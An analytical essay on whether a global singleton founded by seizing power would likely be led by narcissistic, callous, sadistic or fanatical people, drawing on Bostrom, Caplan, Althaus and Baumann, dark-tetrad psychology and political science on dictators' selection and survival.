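# Malevolent and ruthless actors in the formation of a global singleton

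## What a singleton is and why its founders' character might matter

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), this body can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. No singleton has ever existed. Researchers who study catastrophic risks discuss the idea because closer union among states, better surveillance or a sudden technological lead for one group could bring one about, and because a singleton would have no outside rivals and so might last a very long time.

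Since 2020, some writers have taken up the narrower question of what kind of person or small group would probably found a singleton by force or fraud. One argument is that struggles for power favour narcissistic, callous or sadistic people, and that such people could do far more harm ruling the whole world than any past dictator did. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal between the steps of this argument.

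### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom defines a singleton only by its structure. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and that most inhabitants never noticed. A singleton does not have to be a state. Bostrom would also count a world in which every advanced culture had come to hold the same values, or one in which everybody followed a moral code that favoured those who kept it, so long as the code was strict enough to make the whole society act as one agent. People inside a singleton may pursue as many different goals as they do in a liberal democracy. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

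Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space. It could also keep a single elite from using a technological breakthrough against everyone else, so a singleton set up early and by consent might protect people from one set up by conquest. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. His main reason is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, which is rather weak support for a forecast about the entire future.

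### Agreement, integration and seizure

States could create a singleton by agreement, most plausibly after a disaster. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction might push governments further.

Gradual integration would need no founding moment. The economist Bryan Caplan describes how it might go in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The European Union had moved Western and Central Europe "perhaps half-way to regional government" without conquest. Other regions might copy it, trading blocs might harden into political unions, and a world environmental agency with real powers would end up running much of its members' economic policy. Caplan thought a world government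 unrealistic in the near term but likely to emerge over a few centuries. (Britain's departure from the Union in 2020 is a reminder that the process can also run backwards.)

Finally, a person or small group could seize the position. In Bostrom's version, one actor gains a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. Caplan rejects this in a footnote about his correspondence with Bostrom. He argues that modern communications make it highly implausible that a first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough, so world government will come democratically or not at all.

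The disagreement affects how much the character of founders matters, though less than it first appears. The selection argument, which holds that the way people reach power filters for certain personalities, applies mainly to seizures of power. A coup or conquest favours whoever is readiest to deceive and kill, whereas a treaty or slow merger involves many people and produces officials who have faced elections, appointments and vetoes. If Caplan is right, nobody will conquer the world by surprise. But he also fears that a democratic world government, once it exists, will turn totalitarian, and for that to happen somebody in office would have to seize power by dismantling its checks. A singleton with peaceful origins could therefore still fall to the kind of person whom seizures favour.

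### Suffering risks and the loss of rivals

Much of the worry about a cruel singleton comes from people who work on suffering risks, or s-risks. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) describes these as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than Earth has seen. They overlap with extinction risks but are distinct, since an empty universe would be a loss but would contain no suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on s-risks, separates incidental s-risks, which are unintended results of large projects, from harm that powerful beings inflict on purpose. Baumann's nearest historical parallel for the incidental kind is factory farming, in which immense animal suffering is a by-product of making cheap meat. He also lists a malevolent totalitarian dictator among the common s-risk scenarios.

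Cruelty on Earth alone would take a long time to reach that scale. Suppose, in round figures, that 100 billion people have lived so far and that a world state holds 8 billion people who each live for 80 years. About 100 million people are then born under it every year, so it would take a thousand years to rule as many people as had lived before it. A dictator would therefore usually cause an s-risk only if the regime lasted much longer than that, if it settled space, or if the ruler could create vast numbers of artificial minds that can suffer.

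A singleton makes very long rule easier to imagine. Bostrom observes that several things limit the damage when an ordinary state goes bad. Competitors overtake it or invade, some of its people emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and happier neighbours give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would lack all of these limits. Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The most dependable limit left would be the ruler's death, though that may not hold either.

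### From permanent tyranny to the tyrant

Caplan's chapter, which he had already summarised on Econlib (2005), is about this last limit. He argues that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by accident. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure when they were starving millions. Succession changed both countries. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping loosened Mao's system within a few years.

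Caplan argues that totalitarian leaders' successors softened largely because they could see a richer and happier world outside. A totalitarian state can shut that world out, as Albania did, but it then stagnates and its neighbours eventually overwhelm it. A global totalitarian state would avoid this dilemma because it would have no outside world to envy and no rivals to fall behind. Brain scans might also expose secret sceptics in the party, and life extension might make succession rare. Caplan thinks it is reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if life extension had existed.

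Caplan gave a 5% probability to a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He admits these are guesses based on a handful of cases (he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point). *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the risk much lower because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. This objection only partly applies to Caplan's 5%, which is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, not for ever. A later version of the profile puts the chance below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

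Caplan writes about the totalitarian system and says little about personality. He thinks most founders of totalitarian movements are sincere ideologues, and that their successors care more about staying in control. Yet his best evidence concerns individuals. After Stalin died in 1953, the killing fell sharply even though the party, the ideology and the police remained in place.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann shifted attention to individual leaders. They argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had strongly elevated "dark" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness, callousness and sadism), and suggested that such people are often drawn to power and may be good at getting it. In their worst case, a Hitler or a Stalin has artificial intelligence that does what he wants and escapes death by copying his mind onto a computer, with "nobody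 left" to hold his sadism in check. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Althaus's work on the essay, which helps to explain why it gives suffering such a prominent place beside the more usual concern with extinction.

The two men called the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as great-power war, "fairly weak". They also conceded that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, which would make the historical pattern look stronger than it was.

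They published the essay on 29 April 2020 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It won second place and $500 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize* (2020). One judge remarked that others had written about totalitarian systems, but that he had not seen a similar treatment of the people who might form them. The EA Forum's topic page, *Risks from malevolent actors*, calls the essay pioneering and lists it with 352 points and 96 comments. It also cites a 2022 list on which 80,000 Hours called the subject a potential highest priority. The current entry, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, has the weaker rating "sometimes recommended" and mentions very little other work on the topic. All of this interest comes from one small community, and none of it is a test of the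 claims by historians or psychologists.

In the comments under *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, someone who works on improving British government institutions objected that Althaus and Baumann had set aside political reforms too quickly as a crowded field. The commenter wrote that plenty of groups promote democracy, but few look for the specific rules that keep malevolent people out of power, such as voting for parties instead of leaders. Althaus replied that he and Baumann had written little on politics because they knew little about it.

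### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case that a singleton founded by a seizure of power would act on bad values runs as follows.

1. Seizures of power select for dark traits, so that the people who win them are on average more narcissistic, callous or sadistic than the population they come from.
2. The ruler's character shapes what the regime does, over and above its ideology, its institutions and the circumstances of the time.
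3. Without rivals, the ruler's own aims decide outcomes, because defeat, revolt and emigration no longer threaten a ruler who goes too far.
4. Some dark aims include suffering for its own sake, and not just as a way to keep power.

The first two premises concern things that have happened many times, so historians and psychologists can in principle check them. The third can only be inferred from rulers who had rivals, because nobody has ever observed a ruler without them.

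Some risk can remain even if one premise is false. If seizures of power did not favor any particular kind of person, the founder of a singleton would be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Althaus and Baumann say the same of hereditary monarchs and officials chosen by lot. The risk would fall to the share of malevolent people in the population, which is not zero. The second premise is easier to challenge, because Althaus and Baumann themselves think that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individuals.

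The third premise can support opposite conclusions. Past dictators used terror partly because they were afraid of losing power, and a secure ruler might have less use for it. Caplan allows that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that totalitarian rule would not need extreme brutality. The result would be a permanent tyranny, and perhaps a terrible waste of human potential, but it would cause much less pain than Stalin's did.

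So the connection to s-risks depends heavily on the fourth premise. A ruler who is only ruthless has no reason to keep hurting people once it stops being useful, but a sadist does. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that people with quite ordinary personalities may also have a reason, if they belong to a fanatical movement that thinks it morally good to make "wrongdoers" suffer and counts most of humanity among them.

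Researchers have proposed several safeguards. Stable democracies would make seizures of power rarer, and checks on office would limit how much depends on one person's character. Caplan proposes keeping many independent governments so that every ruler has rivals. To keep people with cruel aims out of power, Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolent traits that even a clever candidate could not cheat, used before anyone gains high office or control of a very powerful technology.

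## Malevolence, ruthlessness, vengefulness and fanaticism

Althaus and Baumann want tests that detect malevolent people, which requires a definition of malevolence. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay from the same community, defines it as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. Someone who fails to value his neighbours' well-being would flatten their houses to build a road he wanted, while someone who disvalues it might flatten them just to make the neighbours worse off. On this definition malevolence is a matter of degree, and nearly everybody has a little of it, since hardly anyone cares about strangers as much as about himself.

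Ruthlessness is a willingness to harm others when doing so serves an aim, which may be a good one. A general who shells an occupied town to shorten a war, and is troubled by it for years afterwards, is ruthless but not malevolent. Malevolence can also occur without ruthlessness, as in a clerk who would love to see his colleagues suffer but is afraid of the police. The two traits usually occur together, because it is easier to hurt people one does not care about, so a ruler's record of violence rarely shows which trait caused it.

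To tell these motives apart, it helps to imagine offering a ruler exactly what he wants, just as easily, without hurting anybody. A ruthless ruler with ordinary sympathies would accept at once. A callous one would not object, but he would not give up anything extra for it. A sadist would refuse, because hurting people was part of what he wanted. Real politicians seldom get such a clear choice, but a ruler with no rivals left to frighten would come closer to it.

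### The four dark traits

Psychologists mostly study malevolence through the dark tetrad of sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. All four traits vary continuously, like height, so labels such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off points.

Sadism is the only one of these traits whose definition includes wanting others to suffer. It is the tendency to enjoy causing or watching suffering. Experiments described in *What is malevolence?* suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really in pain, and do not just enjoy a fight. According to *Spiritual well-being and “dark” personality traits*, behavioural studies show that "everyday sadists", ordinary people who score high on the trait, will work for the chance to hurt somebody who has not provoked them, even when they lose something by doing so. It is an open question whether sadists would also want suffering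 they could not observe. The answer matters a great deal for a ruler of billions, who could observe only a small part of what happened to them.

Psychopathy combines callousness, a lack of emotional response to other people's distress, with impulsive, reckless and antisocial behaviour. The callousness tends to come with manipulation, lying and an absence of guilt. Neither set of features implies a wish for others to suffer. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, suggest that psychopathic people may hardly notice the harm they do.

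A Machiavellian, they suggest, notices other people's pain but does not care about it. He sees people as easy to exploit and deserving of it, and he patiently uses them for his own ends. He will cause pain when it benefits him and avoid causing it when it would make trouble for him.

This kind of indifference can still kill on an enormous scale. Reinhard Heydrich, who led the Wannsee conference on the murder of Europe's Jews in 1942, had joined the Nazi party largely because his fiancée thought it a good opening for a man without a career. The conference minutes foresee that many Jews in the labour columns will drop out through "natural reduction". The phrase contains no sign of pleasure in anybody's pain. (Heydrich did become a convinced Nazi, so he is not a pure example of indifference.)

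Narcissism has no agreed definition, but most versions include self-importance, a sense of entitlement and a readiness to exploit people. They do not imply a wish for others to suffer. A narcissist wants admiration and is mainly a danger to those who refuse it. Some clinicians also describe a "malignant" narcissism, which combines narcissism with antisocial behaviour, a paranoid outlook and a sadism that the person accepts as part of himself. The sadism adds a wish for others to suffer, which is a reason to treat "narcissist" and "malignant narcissist" as quite different descriptions of a ruler.

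### D and the question of motive

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018 Moshagen and colleagues proposed that the traits share a common source, the dark factor of personality, or D. They defined it as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Utility includes pleasure and feelings of superiority as well as money and status. Almost any belief can serve as the justification, for example that one is entitled to more than others, that life is a jungle, or that stupid people deserve to be cheated.

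The model behind D resembles the one that psychologists use for general intelligence. It treats a person's answer to any question on a dark-trait questionnaire as a sum:

answer = (a × D) + (b × specific trait) + error

The loadings *a* and *b* measure how strongly that question reflects D and how strongly it reflects a specific trait such as sadism. The model assumes that the specific traits are unrelated to D and to each other. Two questions about different traits can therefore correlate only through D, and their correlation is the product of their loadings on D. In a sample of 77,218 people, the average loading on D was 0.52, so a typical sadism question and a typical narcissism question should correlate at about 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27. Errors cancel out over many questions, so whole questionnaires correlate much more strongly than single questions do.

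On average, D accounted for 78% of the variance that the questions shared, and for 92% in the case of psychopathy. These figures are high partly because of how Moshagen and colleagues chose the questions. They began with 184 items from questionnaires on twelve dark traits and, before fitting the model, dropped about fifty that had little to do with the rest. That was reasonable because they wanted a good measure of D, not a full description of each trait, but it means the 78% overstates how much the original traits overlapped.

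There is better evidence that D reflects more than how people answer questionnaires. In the same study, volunteers tossed a coin twice and could skip a tedious task if they reported two heads, which honest people would report a quarter of the time. Other volunteers divided real money between themselves and a stranger, and some choices let them give up part of their own payment to leave the stranger with less. People with higher D cheated more, kept more and gave up more to hurt the stranger.

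However, D's generality is also a weakness when studying tyrants. The three verbs in its definition, disregarding, accepting and provoking, roughly match the motives that Moshagen and colleagues see as typical of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. A total score adds these together, so two people can have the same D even if one never thinks about his victims and the other thinks of little else. The total hides that difference, which we need in order to judge whether a ruler would go on hurting people once his power was secure.

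The tetrad questionnaires do not reliably distinguish psychopathy from sadism. *Psychopathy and Sadism* (Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, mostly of prisoners and patients. The pooled correlation between the two traits was only 0.24, so they shared about 6% of their variance. Yet in a sample of 1,076 German students who filled in questionnaires, the estimated correlation between the underlying traits was between 0.94 and 0.98. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the higher one corrects for measurement error, but a gap this large suggests that psychopathy and sadism questionnaires given to ordinary people measure nearly the same thing, while clinicians who study offenders can often tell callous offenders from cruel ones.

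Other researchers doubt the categories themselves. Dulović, Smyth and Waldeck compared two models of a standard tetrad questionnaire in 12 samples totalling 7,045 people from 11 countries, and found that five factors fitted the answers better than the intended four. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* reports that some psychologists think D adds little to what ordinary personality tests already measure. They see the common core as just a low score on Honesty-Humility, one of the six dimensions in a widely used model of personality, or on Agreeableness. Isolating sadism by subtracting the common core is also difficult. *On the (number of) aversive traits* points out that nobody had established whether the usual three or four traits are enough to capture that core. If they are not, what remains after the subtraction will still contain some general nastiness.

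D is still a fair summary of how willing someone is to let others suffer so that he can get what he wants, which is worth knowing about a candidate for high office. But it cannot show whether he wants the suffering itself.

### Spite, revenge and retribution

People can also wish to hurt others without taking pleasure in it. Evolutionary biologists use "spite" broadly, for behaviour that harms both others and oneself. They find it in insects and even bacteria, where enjoyment is very unlikely to be the explanation. Moshagen and colleagues define spite more narrowly, as harming others for pleasure even if one suffers too, which is close to sadism. Under either definition, a spiteful ruler would be hard to bargain with, because threats of retaliation do not work well on somebody who is willing to suffer in order to harm others.

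Vengefulness is a disposition to inflict harm in return for a perceived wrong. A vengeful ruler might be quite mild towards people he doesn't think have wronged him, but if he is also suspicious, he can see a wrong in a badly timed joke or a drop in the harvest.

Unlike these traits, retributivism is a moral view. A retributivist holds that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, even if it deters or reforms no one. A person may hold this view because of an angry temperament or reach it calmly through philosophy or religion, and can hold it without enjoying anyone's punishment. Most people's intuitions about punishment are partly retributive. These intuitions usually apply only to a small number of serious criminals and stop well short of torture, but retributivism itself does not set those limits.

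### Fanaticism without dark traits

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay by Althaus and co-authors, describes when such limits disappear. It identifies three components of fanaticism. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their factual and moral beliefs, usually because they think a book, a leader or a party is infallible. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". They also accept any means, including extreme violence, to make their side win.

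The essay argues that the most dangerous form of fanaticism requires certainty, hatred and a willingness to use violence. Its "Bayesian Nazi" hates Jews but holds his racial theories as probabilities, so evidence could in principle change his mind. Someone who is certain and violent but hates nobody has no motive for killing on a large scale, and someone who is certain and full of hatred but rejects violence will mostly spread his views in writing. Strong convictions alone are not enough. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

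None of the components of fanaticism is a dark trait, but together they can make a fairly kind person do terrible things. He has no doubts to make him hesitate. Pity would normally stop him, but he has learned to feel it for the enemy's supposed victims, so sparing an enemy looks like cruelty to the innocent. The sheer number of deaths might still deter him, but almost any number looks small compared with a perfect society that will last forever. His virtues make things worse, because conscientiousness makes him thorough and bravery keeps him going when it becomes dangerous. The essay attributes most deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors. It describes the followers of fanatical movements as frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, alongside conformists and careerists.

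This fanatic is probably malevolent by the letter of the definition, since he disvalues the well-being of his enemies. But his hostility depends on believing that they are guilty. If he became convinced that the condemned people were innocent, he would want to stop, and he might be horrified by what he had done. A sadist who learned the same thing would still want to hurt them, though he might need a new excuse. However, a fanatic's certainty keeps him from accepting such evidence, so even if the difference is real, it may matter little to his victims.

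Self-sacrifice is a more practical sign, since many fanatics will die for their cause, whereas people with strong dark traits generally put themselves first. But it is unreliable, because fanaticism and dark traits often occur in the same person. Dark traits make hatred and violence more attractive, and according to Althaus and his co-authors, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have them to a high degree. Stalin probably had them too, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had any power. Sincere belief in a cause is therefore poor evidence that its leader is harmless.

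### Four rulers whom nobody can resist

The distinctions are easiest to judge with particular people. Each of the following four hypothetical rulers killed many people to gain power and now rules the whole world with no prospect of defeat.

A ruthless conqueror may tolerate his subjects' religions, as the early Mongol Empire did, and use massacres to persuade the next city to surrender. Once there are no cities left to conquer, he loses that reason for massacres and will probably turn to collecting taxes. Life under him could still be dreadful, because he may work people to death in his mines if that is the cheapest way to run them, but he would accept a machine that did the same work. Genghis Khan fits this description imperfectly, since he seems to have believed that Heaven had destined him to rule, which made refusal a kind of impiety. Even so, a conqueror of this kind wants submission,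 whereas a fanatic may go on persecuting people who have already submitted.

A torturer who enjoys cruelty reacts to safety in the opposite way. Fear of revenge or exposure no longer restrains him, so he has no reason to stop and may well get worse, especially if cruelty is addictive. Some psychologists have suggested that it is, but nobody seems to have studied this directly. If he has to see his victims, though, a few hundred might satisfy him, and most of the world could escape his attention. He becomes dangerous on a much larger scale if merely knowing about suffering pleases him, or if he appoints people like himself to run the provinces.

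The harm done by a believer who kills out of duty depends on what his doctrine requires. If it requires only that the enemy be gone, the killing ends when the last enemy is dead or converted, though such movements also tend to find new enemies within their own ranks. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. If the doctrine holds that the wicked deserve to suffer, victory brings no relief, because it gives the believer the means to do what he thinks justice requires. He does not have to watch or enjoy the suffering. Its amount would depend on how many people his creed condemned, so he could be far worse than the sadist.

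The narcissist convinced that he is saving the world is the hardest to predict. *What is malevolence?* stresses that such people often believe their own story. Its example is Amy Carlson, an American cult leader who usually thought she was a divine being called Mother God, but who admitted at least twice, once in tears before her followers, that she was an ordinary human. Such a ruler has some reason to treat people well, because a happy population reflects well on its saviour. But he has no way of learning that a plan has failed, because nobody dares to tell him and he would see the news as betrayal. He can leave defeated rivals alone more easily than critics, because he wanted the critics' admiration. He is likely to persecute anyone who seems ungrateful and to leave large mistakes uncorrected. He seems less likely to torment whole populations deliberately, unless he is also a sadist or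 a fanatic.

### How common the attitudes are

Some of these wishes are not rare. The largest public data set on D holds answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to the D16, a sixteen-question version of the test. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *What is malevolence?* reports the raw percentages for several of the statements.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Milder answer | Strong answer | Total |
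|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them (agreed) | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked got two (agreed) | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make them very uncomfortable (disagreed) | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| Find it hard to see someone suffering (disagreed) | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |

Joking and careless answers do not explain these numbers away. *What is malevolence?* mentions 4% as a possible share of insincere answers to the question about hell. Even if all of those respondents had agreed with the statement, so would about 13% of the rest. Many others probably hid such feelings, since few people like to admit to them.

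*What is malevolence?* treats the hell question as the test's most direct measure of sadism, but the statement leaves open who should suffer and why. Both someone thinking of the man who abused her as a child and someone who enjoys cruelty can agree with it. The mention of hell also brings in spite, at least for people who believe in hell. Others may take it as a figure of speech.

General cruelty may not be the whole explanation. In the table, more people agreed with the hell statement than denied that hurting people would make them uncomfortable, so at least 5% of the sample wanted to make somebody suffer without claiming to be at ease with hurting people. This looks more like hatred of particular people than a general taste for hurting people. There is similar evidence from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, in which about 12% of respondents in 2021 leaned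 towards agreeing that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

Saying yes to a hypothetical question is also very far from acting on it, since nobody in the survey had to take the punch. Single questions are less reliable than whole scales, their meaning may shift in translation, and the percentages are not weighted to match each country's population. On the public website for the D test, about 3% of those who take it average 4 or more out of 5, which amounts to agreeing with every dark statement. These visitors chose to take a test of how dark their personality is, so they are not a random sample.

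The surveys suggest that a singleton's founder, if drawn at random from the population, would have perhaps a one in six chance of wanting some particular people to suffer. They don't show how many of those founders would still want this after ten years in power, or whether they would stop at the people they had in mind.

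## How a seizure of power selects for dark traits

Anyone who founds a singleton by seizing power has been selected at several stages. They must want power, be ready to break rules and kill for it, succeed in the attempt, and then survive rivals who want to replace them. People drop out at every stage. If people with dark traits drop out less often, rulers will on average have stronger dark traits than the people they rule.

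This selection effect does not depend on power changing anybody. In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that a totalitarian dictator soon has to choose between ordinary morality and failure, so unscrupulous people do better in such a system from the start. He was answering people who thought that thugs had founded the totalitarian regimes only by chance, and that decent people could run the same kind of system well.

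### Wanting supreme power

Few people want to rule a country, let alone the world, and the wish fits the dark traits well. A narcissist believes he deserves the position and would enjoy the admiration. Psychologists count ambition as part of Machiavellianism. A sadist might want power so that he could hurt people without being punished. *What is malevolence?* cites research in which all four dark traits correlated with a motive to gain power, though sadism may be linked with dominance only because it overlaps with the other traits. Hayek repeated a comparison by the economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who disliked power were about as likely to end up running a collectivist state as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

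Knight's comparison leaves out people who neither love nor dislike power but want it for something else. Many revolutionaries have wanted it for a cause. Others may try to take it because they fear who might otherwise take it first. Hayek notes that people who fear a dictatorship run by bad men may decide that good men should set one up before that happens. He thought this was a mistake, though an understandable one, and it would presumably be more tempting in a race for a technology that gave the winner permanent control.

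Whether a seizure of power selects for psychopathy is also doubtful. Many psychopathic people lack long-term goals, and someone who loses interest in power after a few weeks will not gain much of it.

### Breaking rules and killing

Hayek's argument applies mainly to this stage. He wrote that a totalitarian state needs many jobs done efficiently for the sake of a higher end, even though everybody knows the jobs are bad in themselves. People with traditional morals are reluctant to do them, and so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". His examples were the Gestapo, the concentration camps, the propaganda ministry and the SS, and he thought people reached the highest positions through places like these. A coup selects for the same readiness much faster. Somebody has to arrest the president and tell the soldiers to fire if a crowd gathers, and anyone who can't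 give that order will lose to a more ruthless rival.

People high in D are also more likely to see life as an amoral struggle for resources. *What is malevolence?* suggests that this leads them to consider a wider range of actions. For example, someone who never rules out blackmail has an option that a more scrupulous rival lacks.

But this stage directly rewards ruthlessness, so a reluctant general or a fanatic who kills out of duty can get through it without enjoying the killing. Sadists may well get through it more easily than other people. Hayek accepted that most supporters of a totalitarian movement approve of terrible acts out of "unselfish devotion to an ideal", but he did not extend this excuse to those who guide its policy.

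The effect should also be weaker when the seizure is less violent. Hayek conceded that a transition without violence might produce "a better type of leader", although he expected the resulting system to be nearly as intolerable. This implies that the method of taking power partly determines who ends up leading, whatever the system, which is a little awkward for him. The method also matters for the route that worries Caplan, in which an elected world government turns totalitarian from within. An official who removes checks on power one at a time needs lies, patience and some intimidation, which favours a Machiavellian but gives little advantage to someone skilled at violence.

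### Succeeding

Dark traits help and hinder people most visibly during the attempt to seize power. Some psychopathic people are fearless, charming and good at manipulation. Machiavellians plan far ahead. Grandiose narcissists tend to be extraverted and to seem charismatic, at least to people who have just met them.

Impulsiveness can hold back people with dark traits. *What is malevolence?* notes that the impulsive, antisocial part of psychopathy is associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness, and calls it "somewhat reassuring" that this part tends to accompany callousness. People with narcissistic personality disorder have higher rates of alcoholism and depression. Narcissists also lie about their achievements to win admiration, then lose it when others find out.

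The recklessness of many psychopaths is only limited reassurance, because callousness and recklessness don't always occur together. Callous people who are also reckless mostly fail early, so those who get as far as plotting a coup will be unusually patient for callous people, and also the hardest to spot.

Plotters have to trust one another with a secret that could get them all shot, and trust their leader to keep his promises once he no longer needs them. A leader known for betrayal will therefore struggle to find recruits or have to offer them more. Even a plot with powerful backers can fail if their subordinates refuse to carry out orders. The Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the heads of the KGB, the army and the interior ministry, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three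 days.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the allies recognise the dark traits. People with strong dark traits tend to hide them, and a plot is often too short for a good first impression to wear off. Allies may also want a ruthless leader. Seizures of power usually happen in unstable times, when boldness and a tolerance for risk are more useful than in stable ones. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, has argued that revolutionary politics selects for ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders. *What is malevolence?* goes further and suggests that some environments, such as the top of the North Korean state, may select for dark traits so strongly that their rarity in the rest of the population hardly matters.

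### Surviving rivals

Selection continues after someone wins power. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models a dictator who governs with a coalition of allies. No court can enforce their agreements, so they all rest on the threat of violence. The dictator can use his position to take a little more power at the allies' expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. While that threat is credible, the dictatorship is "contested". If he succeeds at this enough times, the allies can no longer remove him, and the dictatorship becomes "established".

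In Svolik's data on dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or nearly half of all the dictators. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years.

Stalin is the best-known winner of this kind of contest. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), a chapter of Svolik's book on authoritarian rule, describes how he began as an obscure associate of more brilliant revolutionaries, then defeated his rivals one after another until the main Soviet institutions answered to him personally. Lenin had led the seizure of power in 1917, and Stalin won a later contest among the few people whom the revolution had brought to the top. The person who ends up ruling may therefore have darker traits than the person who led the coup.

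In a contested dictatorship, the advantage goes to someone who can take power in steps too small to provoke a rebellion. This again suits a Machiavellian better than a narcissist, who may not be able to resist seizing power openly. A lack of loyalty also helps, because the people who must be removed are often old friends.

A suspicious ruler notices plots early, but he also creates them, since an ally who expects to die in the next purge has little to lose by rebelling. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, give a reason why trust might help a ruler more than suspicion. Every dictator needs an army strong enough to protect him, but such an army can also overthrow him. Rebel leaders often escape this dilemma. During a long war they must hand real control to their commanders to win battles, and by the time they take the capital each side knows from experience that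 the other keeps its word. A leader who betrayed his commanders during the war would probably never take the capital. Regimes founded by rebels who shared power this way typically last a very long time.

But the trust that Meng and Paine describe is between comrades and need not extend to anyone else. It can also end, as it did between Mao and several of his old comrades during the Cultural Revolution.

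Allies can fail to stop a ruler for reasons unrelated to his personality. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that even when a dictator shares power widely, allies who lack cohesion cannot hold him back. Each ally may also prefer that somebody else take the risk of acting. If so, staying in power is weaker evidence of the ruler's abilities than it seems, and the last stage may select mainly for rulers whose allies are badly organised.

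### Illustration: a trait that helps at every stage

The arguments on both sides can be turned into a simple calculation. Its multipliers are invented. Suppose that 2% of people have a strong dark trait, and that compared with everyone else they are 5 times as likely to try to seize supreme power. Among those who try, they are twice as likely to succeed, and among those who succeed, 1.5 times as likely to last. The convenient way to combine these numbers is with odds, meaning the number of people with the trait divided by the number without it:

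odds among rulers = (0.02 / 0.98) × 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.306

Odds of 0.306 correspond to a share of 0.306 / 1.306, or about 23%.

| Group | Odds of having the trait | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.020 | 2% |
| Those who try | 0.102 | 9% |
| Those who succeed | 0.204 | 17% |
| Those who last | 0.306 | 23% |

Modest advantages at each stage multiply, so rulers can differ greatly from the public even if no single stage selects strongly for the trait. Still, about 77% of these rulers do not have it. For half of them to have it, the product of the three advantages would have to be 49 instead of 15.

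The starting share is the best-supported input, but it is still uncertain. *What is malevolence?* puts both psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at 2% of the population or more. A meta-analysis of 16 samples estimated psychopathy at 4.5% across all the tests used, but only 1.2% with the Psychopathy Checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. With the same multipliers, psychopaths would make up 41% and 15% of rulers, respectively.

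The calculation treats the trait as something people either have or lack, although dark traits vary continuously. It also needs each multiplier to be right for the people who have reached that stage, which is easy to get wrong. People without dark traits who try to overthrow a government are likely to be unusually brave, well organised or fanatical, and may be as good at it as the psychopaths. If impulsiveness made people with the trait half as likely to succeed, instead of twice as likely, they would make up only 7% of rulers.

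### Illustration: a weak correlation and an extreme position

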